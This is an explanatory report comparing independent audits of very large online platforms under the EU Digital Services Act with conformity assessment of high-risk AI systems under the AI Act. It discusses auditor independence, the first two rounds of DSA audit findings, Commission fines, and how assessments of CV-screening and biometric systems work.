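# Audits and conformity assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act

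## Who checks compliance under each law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act are European Union (EU) regulations, so they bind companies directly in every member state. The DSA, passed in 2022, covers online services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, covers AI systems and the models inside them.

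The DSA requires the largest online services to pay an outside firm to audit their compliance every year. The AI Act requires companies to show that a high-risk AI system meets legal requirements before they sell it. For most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, the company does this assessment itself. The act's separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, requires no such assessment.

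### Checking conduct and checking a product

In an independent audit, an outside firm that must be free of conflicts of interest judges whether a provider (in the DSA, the company that runs the service) met its obligations over a past period, usually a year. Under the DSA, these obligations include keeping a searchable archive of advertisements and offering users at least one way of ranking content that does not rely on profiling them. A company can meet such a duty for part of the year and then breach it, so the auditor has to examine conduct over time.

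A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows that a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells it or puts it into use. It comes from EU product-safety law, which has long required it of makers of toys, lifts and medical devices. Under the AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The assessor examines a design, and once the provider has shown that the design conforms, it needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

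Like other EU product laws, the AI Act states its requirements broadly and leaves the technical detail to standards. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the EU cites them in its Official Journal. A product that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities accept that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company can comply in another way, but it must then demonstrate that its product meets the requirements. Under Article 44 of the DSA, the Commission must promote voluntary standards, including standards for auditing, but following them brings no such presumption.

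Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, observe that people use terms such as "conformity assessment", "compliance" and "auditing" almost interchangeably, which disperses responsibility. The confusion matters in practice because a conformity assessment takes place before sale and cannot catch harm that results when a company later runs the system carelessly. An audit might catch it, but only after users have been harmed. After sale, the AI Act instead requires the provider to monitor its system according to a written plan and allows public authorities to investigate.

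### The company, a firm it pays, or a public authority

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields from nursing homes to financial statements. It starts from the conventional classification, in which a company checks its own products in a first-party audit, a contractual counterparty such as a buyer checks them in a second-party audit, and an ostensibly independent body hired for the purpose checks them in a third-party audit. It also distinguishes internal oversight, by people with an employment or contractual tie to the company, from external oversight, by people with no such tie.

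By those definitions, a DSA auditor is a third party but not external. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for DSA audits, defines an auditing organisation as one that the audited provider "has contracted". The provider therefore chooses and pays its auditor.

Both laws also rely on the company's own staff. Under the DSA, a very large service must have compliance officers who are independent of its operations and whose tasks include organising and supervising the company's side of the audit. Terzis and colleagues point out that these officers must also make sure the company identifies and reduces its risks, so they have a stake in what the auditor finds. Under the AI Act, self-assessment is the main route. Providers of high-risk systems in seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which involves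 no outside body.

The eighth area is biometrics, such as remote face recognition. A provider of a biometric system may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise the system must be assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The provider may choose any notified body, but if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, a public authority acts as the notified body. An AI system in a regulated product follows the procedure for that product.

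*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act to give the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine. If such a system is high-risk and needs a third-party assessment, the Commission chooses a notified body to carry it out on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays that body directly.

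The conformity assessment procedures in Article 43 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk AI systems. The act requires no such assessment before a general-purpose model is released, though the model can benefit from a presumption of conformity if its provider follows a harmonised standard. A hiring tool built on the model may well be a high-risk system, in which case the tool's provider must assess the tool's conformity. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from such models), to evaluate the model and assess its systemic risks. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Recital 114 adds that providers should evaluate the model in particular before they first put it on the market.

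Public authorities impose the sanctions under both laws. The maximum DSA fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Digital Services Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, a page advertising such audits by the accounting firm Grant Thornton. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum AI Act fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most duties concerning AI systems and for breaches concerning general-purpose models.

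| | DSA: very large platforms and search engines | AI Act: high-risk AI systems | AI Act: general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated | AI systems in uses listed in Annex III or in regulated products under Annex I, subject to the exceptions in Article 6 | Models able to do many different tasks |
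| What triggers the check | Designation | The plan to sell the system or put it into use; later, a substantial modification | Nothing: no conformity assessment applies |
| Who does it | An outside audit firm | The provider itself for most Annex III uses; a notified body for some biometric systems and some regulated products | No conformity assessor; providers must evaluate models with systemic risk, and the Commission supervises providers |
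| Who chooses and pays the checker | The provider does both | The provider, as a rule; the Commission chooses the notified body for systems under the AI Office, and the provider pays | There is no checker to choose or pay |
| How often | At least once a year | Once before sale, and again after a substantial modification; a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years (Annex III) or five (Annex I) | No set interval |
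| What is published | The audit report and the provider's response to it, within three months of the provider's receiving the audit report, minus confidential parts | An entry in an EU database for most Annex III systems, but no assessment report | No audit report or certificate |
| What sanction follows a breach | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; loss of the certificate; withdrawal from the market | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

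The DSA column covers few services. The second yearly round of DSA audits, for 2024/25, covered 23, according to *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact by staff of the audit firm KPMG. The duties in the AI Act column start to apply only in December 2027.

The two laws overlap where an AI system forms part of a very large platform or search engine, or is one itself. Recital 32 of the 2026 regulation makes the DSA's risk assessment and audit the "first point of entry" for examining such a system, while the AI Office keeps its power to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Under the same recital, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office may therefore need the company's consent to act on the findings of a DSA audit, which may be the first outside examination of the system.

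### The independence rules in Article 37(3)

Since a DSA auditor depends on its client for the contract and the fee, much rests on the rules that are meant to keep it honest. Article 37(3) of the DSA, in the text of the Council of the European Union, requires the auditor to be independent of the provider and of any legal person connected to it, and to have no conflicts of interest with them. In particular:

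- The auditor must not have sold them non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit begins, and must commit itself to selling them none in the 12 months after it ends.
- The auditor must not have carried out Article 37 audits for them for more than 10 consecutive years.
- The auditor's fee must not depend on the result of the audit.

The auditor also needs proven expertise in risk management, technical competence, and proven objectivity and professional ethics.

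Good evidence supports the limit on other services. Raji and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Causholli and others, which found that financial auditors did poorer work for clients that seemed willing to buy other services from them in future. The 12-month commitment after the audit is meant to address this temptation, but it covers only related services. Terzis and colleagues note that the delegated regulation's examples of these include consultancy, software, training and content moderation. They also point out that, after the first draft, the Commission added that the rules on conflicts of interest should not exclude a firm that has audited the company's financial accounts. They read this as an invitation to the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), and doubt that such a firm would lightly publish a negative report on a client whose accounts it also audits.

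Ten years is a long time to keep the same auditor, and the limit counts only audits under Article 37, not a firm's years as financial auditor. Raji and colleagues report an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. But auditors also need time to understand a complicated client, and Raji and colleagues give a large platform's advertising data as an example. The evidence on forced rotation in financial auditing is mixed and does not support any particular number of years.

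The rule on fees is the weakest of the three because it forbids bonuses for a clean report, but an audit firm that hopes to win next year's contract has a reason to be lenient without one. Raji and colleagues note that car owners who can choose their inspectors tend to move to lenient ones. They also describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firm under audit. They recommend that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay it. The DSA already has a model for such a fund in Article 43, under which the Commission charges the same companies a yearly fee, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income, to pay for its own supervision. That fee does not pay for the audits.

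In every system Raji and colleagues surveyed where the company selects and pays a third-party auditor, the auditors must be accredited as a safeguard. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act contains no accreditation scheme. The AI Act is closer to established practice on this point, because its notified bodies need an official designation, which the authorities can withdraw.

### Six questions for judging a check

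Whether a check deserves to be called a meaningful audit depends on more than independence. Six questions, drawn mainly from the work of Raji and colleagues, serve as a yardstick:

1. Is the checker independent of the company?
2. Does the checker have access to the data, systems and people it needs?
3. Are the criteria clear?
4. Does the checker test how the product or service behaves?
5. Is the result public?
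6. Does anything follow from it?

The evidence that these questions matter comes mostly from other industries and from the United States, and Raji and colleagues call it selective. Good answers to some questions can't simply offset bad answers to others. For example, they suggest that access may matter only when the auditor is also independent. They warn that if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and has little to do after the audit, a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit".

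Article 37(2) of the DSA requires the provider to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and to answer its questions. How the provider complies matters as much as the duty itself. One study of PwC's factory monitoring found that the auditors had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. Companies often cite trade secrets to justify withholding information, but some testing methods protect those secrets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, tests face-recognition software through an interface that protects the underlying model.

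When criteria are vague, audit results can be arbitrary. Food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, though training and peer review made them more consistent in a trial. Raji and colleagues advise replacing "Is there bias?" with a question an auditor can answer, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law. But very detailed standards encourage box-ticking. The DSA requires very large services to assess systemic risk, meaning harm to society from the service, and Terzis and colleagues fear that auditors will fall back on whatever is easy to standardise. Article 37(5) would allow this, because an auditor may leave an element unaudited if it explains why.

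An auditor can read a company's policies without learning much about its product. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, commissioned an audit that covered the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the data or models. Researchers can test products more directly, for example through a "sock-puppet" audit, in which they create fake users and record what a platform shows them. Behavioural tests still miss problems they don't measure. For years, NIST tested face-recognition systems without comparing demographic groups, so it missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

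Publication lets outsiders check the auditor as well as the company. The PwC monitoring reports were confidential, so researchers and campaigners could not verify them. The DSA requires providers to publish their audit reports, but Article 42(5) lets them remove confidential information and anything that might endanger security or harm users. Only the Commission and the national regulator receive the full version, with the provider's reasons for each removal.

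A negative audit opinion under the DSA carries no fine in itself. The provider has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, and it may decline them if it gives reasons and sets out any alternative measures it has taken. What happens next depends largely on whether the Commission acts and whether the next audit checks the same point again. Facebook, for example, had said it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, but it took repeated audits by outsiders to show that it had not.

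## Carrying out and judging an audit of a very large platform

Under the delegated regulation on DSA audits, an Article 37 audit begins with a written contract between the provider and the auditor. The contract must state which obligations the audit covers, what access the auditor gets and when the work is due, and they must attach it to the final report. The audit covers every duty in Chapter III of the DSA that applies to the service, from publishing a contact point to managing systemic risk, and any voluntary codes of conduct the provider has signed. For Facebook, this came to 66 obligations in 2024.

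Only five firms audited the 19 services that published a first audit report in late 2024. EY audited ten of them, Deloitte four and KPMG three, while FTI Consulting audited X and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, credits EY with nine but lists ten services. Ten also fits Albert's count in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, which attributes 17 of the 19 audits to EY, Deloitte and KPMG together.

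### Setting the criteria

The DSA often uses imprecise terms such as "timely", "frequently" and "without undue delay", so an auditor needs a benchmark for each duty. The delegated regulation calls these benchmarks "audit criteria" and requires the auditor to state them in the report. But under Article 10(2)(a), the auditor defines them from information the provider supplies, including the provider's own benchmarks.

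In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel found that EY's criteria for auditing Facebook were mostly copied from the statute, with Meta's own definitions of terms added where it had them. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

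Article 38 requires Facebook and Instagram to offer a ranking option that does not use profiling. Campaigners had complained that this option was "non-sticky", meaning that a user's choice of it did not last. EY raised no objection, and Holznagel thinks this is because EY had never worked out what an effective choice would require.

He blames the auditors more than the regulation. In his view, a provider's benchmarks can supply compatible metrics, but an auditor that also adopts the provider's interpretation of the law is no longer assessing compliance with the DSA, as Article 37(1) requires. That seems right as a reading of the law, but the auditors can fairly point to the Commission's consultation. According to Zornetta, major audit firms said then that leaving the criteria to auditors would make audits harder to compare and could undermine their independence. The Commission still left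 the criteria to auditors so that good practice could develop.

Some auditors did interpret the law. Platforms must send the Commission's public database a statement of reasons for each moderation decision "without undue delay". Deloitte found that Zalando had not met this requirement because it sent some statements several weeks late. FTI applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions.

Even EY's approach made useful information public. The Facebook audit showed that Meta takes "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours. It also showed that a user must break the rules seven times in a year before Meta counts this as "frequently" posting illegal content, and that the penalty then starts with a 24-hour block. The audit made it possible for outsiders to criticise this threshold, which Holznagel calls surprisingly friendly to offenders.

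### Gathering evidence and testing

The auditor must reach its conclusions with reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. This is demanding because the auditor must state positively that the provider complied. Some respondents to the consultation wanted limited assurance, a lower level at which an auditor only has to state that it found no evidence of a material misstatement. Zornetta notes that there are few precedents for applying reasonable assurance to qualitative corporate systems. Most of the auditors worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on non-financial information, but the auditors of X and Wikipedia did not.

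An auditor can examine the company's controls, such as approval steps and quality checks, or test outcomes, such as by sampling moderation decisions. Auditors mostly used the second method, called substantive testing, in the first round. Some of these tests revealed errors that no outsider could have seen. Deloitte applied Zalando's own method to Zalando's internal data and got different figures from those in the company's transparency report. Deloitte could not verify LinkedIn's published figures because LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps and systems that produced them.

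Auditors often tested small samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) reports that EY typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250, and at least 15 more if it found an exception. If 5% of a platform's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 25 will contain no errors about 28% of the time. If 1% are wrong, or 10,000 in every million, this rises to 78%. A sample of 25 is reasonable for an automated step that works the same way each time, such as sending a receipt. It is much less informative about human judgements on posts in the EU's 24 official languages. The delegated regulation requires samples to be representative.

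The other firms disclosed less about their sampling. Sekwenz and colleagues found that KPMG mostly used random samples, which were larger when the risk was higher, and that Deloitte combined statistical methods with its own judgement without naming the models it used.

X's auditor, FTI, found X fully compliant with the duty to submit statements of reasons to the Commission's database. X's transparency report listed 19,828 actions taken by automated moderation for breaches of its terms, but the database contained no statement in which X reported using automated means. Zornetta infers that FTI checked whether X had sent statements but not whether they were complete or accurate. A larger sample would not have helped, because FTI failed to compare these two public sources.

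#### Algorithms

Testing was weakest on recommender systems, the software that selects what each user sees. Article 10(5) of the delegated regulation requires auditors to analyse algorithmic systems, but it makes tests compulsory only if the auditor still has "reasonable doubts". In its YouTube audit, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of the algorithms, saying that they may contain bias and may not work as intended. Holznagel points out that this is a reason to test them. He found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn.

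*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors handled three sets of rules in four reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The rules covered users' control over recommendations, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive data such as health or political opinions.

The result of an audit can depend on how one term is defined, as the rule on advertising to minors shows. Article 28(2) bans advertising based on profiling when a service knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. A proper audit of this rule has to test how well the service recognises minors. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors took "reasonable certainty" to mean the user's stated age. Meta passed because it shows no advertisements to users it identifies as minors. But a 14-year-old who signed up as a 19-year-old counts as an adult under this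 definition, so the audit provides no information about the advertisements she sees.

YouTube uses several sources of data to judge a user's age. EY reported that YouTube did this with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no error rate and did not explain how it had checked. KPMG issued a disclaimer of opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors, so the reader learns nothing about how TikTok determines age.

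KPMG was more candid about TikTok's recommender system. It said it could not establish that users' choices had changed their recommendations throughout the period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. If so, an auditor that admits what it could not check makes its client look worse. Solarova and colleagues recommend sock-puppet audits, which would test the advertising rule directly. However, they read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential versions may describe more testing.

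#### Systemic risk

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the delegated regulation, auditors must examine whether the provider identified its risks diligently and whether its measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". Albert, who reviewed all 19 first-round reports, found that auditors mostly checked whether a documented process existed and whether each risk had a corresponding measure.

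A provider must carry out an extra risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the systemic risks covered by the DSA. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this. They did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed this way. That would have required them to decide what counts as critical, and neither the law nor the Commission had given them a benchmark.

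### From conclusions to an overall opinion

For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" means the provider complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that are not substantive. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion, it must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

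The overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing services because a service with one failure gets the same negative label as one with 17. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts negative overall opinions for 16 of 19 services (84%) in 2024 and 19 of 23 (83%) in 2025.

The conclusions on individual obligations are more informative, but the percentages depend on what one does with disclaimers. In Zornetta's count for 2024, Facebook had 47 positive conclusions, 5 of "partly compliant", none negative and 14 obligations without a verdict. Leaving out the 14 gives 47 of 52, or 90% positive. Counting every applicable obligation gives 47 of 66, or 71%. Her counts for seven of the services show how far the two figures can diverge:

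| Service (auditor) | Positive | Partly compliant | Negative | No conclusion | Positive, as share of conclusions | Positive, as share of applicable obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (EY) | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 90% | 71% |
| TikTok (KPMG) | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 83% | 76% |
| AliExpress (KPMG) | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 68% | 51% |
| Booking.com (Deloitte) | 33 | 0 | 17 | 30 | 66% | 41% |
| Zalando (Deloitte) | 64 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 93% | 74% |
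| X (FTI) | 72 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 89% | 87% |
| Wikipedia (Holistic AI) | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The zeros in the negative column may be wrong. Zornetta's figures show no negative conclusions for 11 services in 2024, including Facebook and TikTok, but KPMG counts only one such service, Wikipedia. KPMG's count is more likely to be right because KPMG audited TikTok itself, and Solarova and colleagues also mention negative conclusions for TikTok. Zornetta's total for Zalando also shows no negatives, although her breakdown by article lists it as non-compliant on transparency reporting.

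Her "partly compliant" category probably contains some negative conclusions, because it includes EY's finding that Facebook had not reported its restrictions on monetisation "as required", which describes a breach. She may also have counted too many conclusions as positive. Across all 19 services, she counts 89% of the conclusions reached as positive, while KPMG counts 72% for the same reports.

That gap of 17 percentage points is a reason to be cautious about any claim of progress. KPMG reports that positive conclusions rose from 72% in 2024 to 79% in 2025, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The shares of the three types of conclusion add up to 100% in each year, so they appear to leave out disclaimers. The number of services also grew from 19 to 23, and one of the new ones, the pornography site Stripchat, received only positive conclusions. X had nine negative conclusions in 2024,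 by Zornetta's count, and none in 2025 after it changed auditor. KPMG also sells DSA audits, so it has an interest in showing that they lead to improvement.

Wikipedia's results are another reason to interpret these figures cautiously. It had no negative conclusions in 2024 but the highest share of negative conclusions of any service in 2025, with the same auditor. Part of the increase may come from KPMG's counting method, which took the auditor's opinion on each DSA article as a whole and applied it to every obligation in that article.

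Results for single obligations are easier to interpret. Article 16(5) requires a platform to tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. Of the services to which this obligation applied, 43% failed it in 2025, up from 15% in 2024. On the duty to assess systemic risk, 32% of services received a positive conclusion, 45% a positive conclusion with comments, and 5% a negative one. Auditors could not reach a conclusion for the other 18%.

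The set of services will soon change again because the Commission designated ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

### Obligations that the Commission is investigating

Auditors give disclaimers, meaning they reach no conclusion, for two different reasons. Deloitte lacked sufficient evidence at Booking.com and Zalando, which is itself a finding about the companies' records. At Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress, auditors withheld conclusions because the Commission was investigating the platforms. EY did so for 14 provisions at Facebook, including those on systemic risk, protecting minors, manipulative design and researchers' access to data, and KPMG did so for six at TikTok.

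EY explained that it could not be confident of having enough evidence to form an opinion, because the Commission might hold significant evidence that contradicted EY's. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, recommends withholding a conclusion in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

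Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 lets an auditor skip a provision because a regulator is investigating it. If the findings are sensitive, the provider can remove them from the public version. EY also can't blame a lack of cooperation, since it wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. His best evidence is FTI's audit of X, which reached conclusions on systemic risk while the Commission was investigating the same duties.

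The auditors' worry is understandable, because reasonable assurance is hard to give when someone else may hold decisive evidence. But an auditor never sees all the evidence, and its job is to report on what it has examined. The practice also leaves unaudited the obligations where a second opinion would be most useful, and this can go on for years if appeals follow the investigation. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed the question by December 2025.

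The firms don't apply the approach consistently. In 2025, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of Commission investigations, even though it reached no negative conclusion on any individual obligation. For the same reason, EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion.

### Recommendations and the choice of the next auditor

When an opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures. X made full use of its freedom to decline them.

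In 2024 FTI was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on systemic risk. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X told FTI that a separate assessment of data risks existed but did not produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X left up more borderline content but showed it to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a way to reduce risk, when it might also create risk.

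X refused to implement these recommendations. It cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, which followed the European Contact Group's position and withheld conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating.

The DSA does not require a company to keep its auditor, and X's motive for changing can only be inferred. Albert notes that AliExpress was the only other service of the original 19 to change auditor between the first two rounds. It appears to have moved from KPMG to FTI, which Zornetta names as the auditor in its December 2025 report, so not every change is to a more cautious firm. Still, the rules let a provider replace a critical auditor after one year, and X's second report gave no verdict on the duties under investigation.

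In 2026 Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would drive users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, which Pornhub had kept as its auditor despite a critical audit the year before, rejected that argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Repeating the finding at least puts the disagreement on the public record, but the auditor cannot resolve it.

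### Audit opinions and Commission decisions

The Commission has disagreed with an auditor most clearly over X. FTI, the auditor that was toughest on systemic risk, concluded in 2024 that X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the DSA requires. The Commission disagreed in its preliminary findings, and on 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations, including the one on researchers' access. The fine also covered X's advertising archive, which, as KPMG notes, lacked essential data and was hard to access.

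The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in connection with the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit goods. In 2024 KPMG had withheld conclusions on 19 of the company's obligations, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, because of the Commission's investigation. KPMG therefore neither cleared AliExpress on those duties nor warned of any problems with them.

Two fines are too few to measure how accurate the audits are, and the Commission's decisions are open to appeal. But its requests for information suggest the same conclusion. By January 2026 it had sent 58, most often about systemic risk, followed by recommender systems. In the 2025 audits, KPMG counted no negative conclusions on the DSA's specific rules for recommender systems. Those rules mainly require platforms to explain their systems and offer users options, so a platform can comply even if its recommendations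 cause harm. Any such harm falls under the systemic risk duties, for which auditors mostly checked procedures or gave no conclusion.

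## Assessing a high-risk AI system and the standards it relies on

The AI Act's conformity assessments have no track record comparable to that of the DSA audits because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Any judgement of them has to rest on the legal text, the standards and experience with other products.

The EU postponed these duties in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026 and in effect since 27 July. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products under Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. According to the recitals, standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original schedule would have raised costs too much.

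The act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under recital 39, one unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling that design for years without assessing it.

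### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

The provider makes this decision itself. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, but Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
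- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the list. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify for the exemption because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that scores applicants would not, because it uses personal data to predict how well someone will do a job, which is profiling. Tools in between, such as one that highlights relevant experience for a recruiter, are harder to classify.

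A provider that claims the exemption avoids the conformity assessment and the requirements it checks. It must still write down its reasoning before sale, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry by removing the summary of the provider's grounds and the list of member states where the system is available. The public can still see which condition the provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied. The change saves providers little work, since they have to document their reasoning anyway, and it removes the part of the entry that outsiders could have challenged.

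### Internal control of a CV-screening tool

Suppose a company wants to sell a tool that ranks job applicants. Article 43(2) requires it to use internal control, and it cannot opt for a notified body instead. Under *Annex VI*, the provider carries out three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This system is the set of written policies and procedures by which the company designs, tests and monitors its AI.
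2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the act.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the monitoring after sale, are consistent with the technical documentation.

Most of the substance is in the second check, which covers the Section 2 requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) turns these into questions, such as whether the provider used high-quality datasets for training, validation and testing. For the CV tool, the provider would have to examine whether its training data, perhaps a record of past hiring decisions, favoured men. It would also have to make sure that recruiters can understand the ranking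 and override it.

Annex VI prescribes no tests of its own. The provider runs tests while developing the system and then reviews its own record of them. The act also gives no figure for an acceptable difference between groups. If a tool shortlisted 20% of male applicants and 17% of equally qualified female applicants, one provider might treat the gap as a defect and another might accept it, and both could conclude that they had met the requirement.

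Once the provider is satisfied that the system complies, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for that compliance. It then affixes the CE mark, in digital form if the product is software, and registers itself and the system in the EU database. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. On a CV tool, the CE mark means only that the provider itself has declared the product compliant. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears with the mark.

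An unplanned change counts as a substantial modification, and so requires a new assessment, if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Adapting the CV tool to choose which employees to dismiss would count. A customer that makes such a change becomes the provider and must do the assessment. The 2026 amendment spells out that the original provider must give that customer technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to do this if it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

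### Outside assessment of a remote biometric identification system

A system that recognises people's faces as they walk through a railway station also falls under Annex III, if the law permits its use. Under Article 43(1), the provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, a notified body is required only for the restricted part.

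In December 2026, a notified body would have to assess a biometric system, because the only standard that the European Commission has cited for the AI Act, EN 18286, is not enough to allow self-assessment. EN 18286 covers the quality management system under Article 17, which is in Section 3 of Chapter III, while Article 43(1) makes self-assessment depend on standards for the requirements in Section 2. A copy of the Commission's revised request for standards likewise describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15. A provider that followed EN 18286 would still have no harmonised standard for its system's accuracy or training data.

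If the standards bodies finish the missing standards and the Commission cites them, a provider that applies them can assess its own face-recognition system. This could happen before the duties start, and it would remove the only compulsory outside check on any of the uses in Annex III.

That check is much more demanding than internal control. Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another, so it cannot apply to several and choose the most lenient. The notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand more evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

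A notified body can get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity and made a reasoned request. A tester can measure error rates without this access by using an interface, as NIST does for face recognition. The restriction could matter more when the tester needs to find out why the errors occur.

The notified body either issues a certificate or refuses it with detailed reasons. If it refuses because of the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the quality management system periodically, can visit the premises and may test the system again. The provider must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance.

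Some of these safeguards are weaker when police use the system. Article 46 lets an authority authorise a system before the assessment is complete for exceptional reasons such as public security, and in urgent cases the police may start using the system and request authorisation afterwards. Police systems also go into a non-public section of the EU database.

### AI inside regulated products

An AI system that serves as a safety component of a lift or a medical device is high-risk if the law on that product requires an outside assessment. The assessment under that law must then also cover the AI Act's requirements. If the product law lets manufacturers opt out of assessment by a notified body when they follow harmonised standards, they may do so only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act.

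Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped these procedures and found that many cover the product but not how the company manages quality. They warned that the Commission's proposed amendment would fix this, but that nobody would then have to test the AI system itself where a product law relies only on quality assurance.

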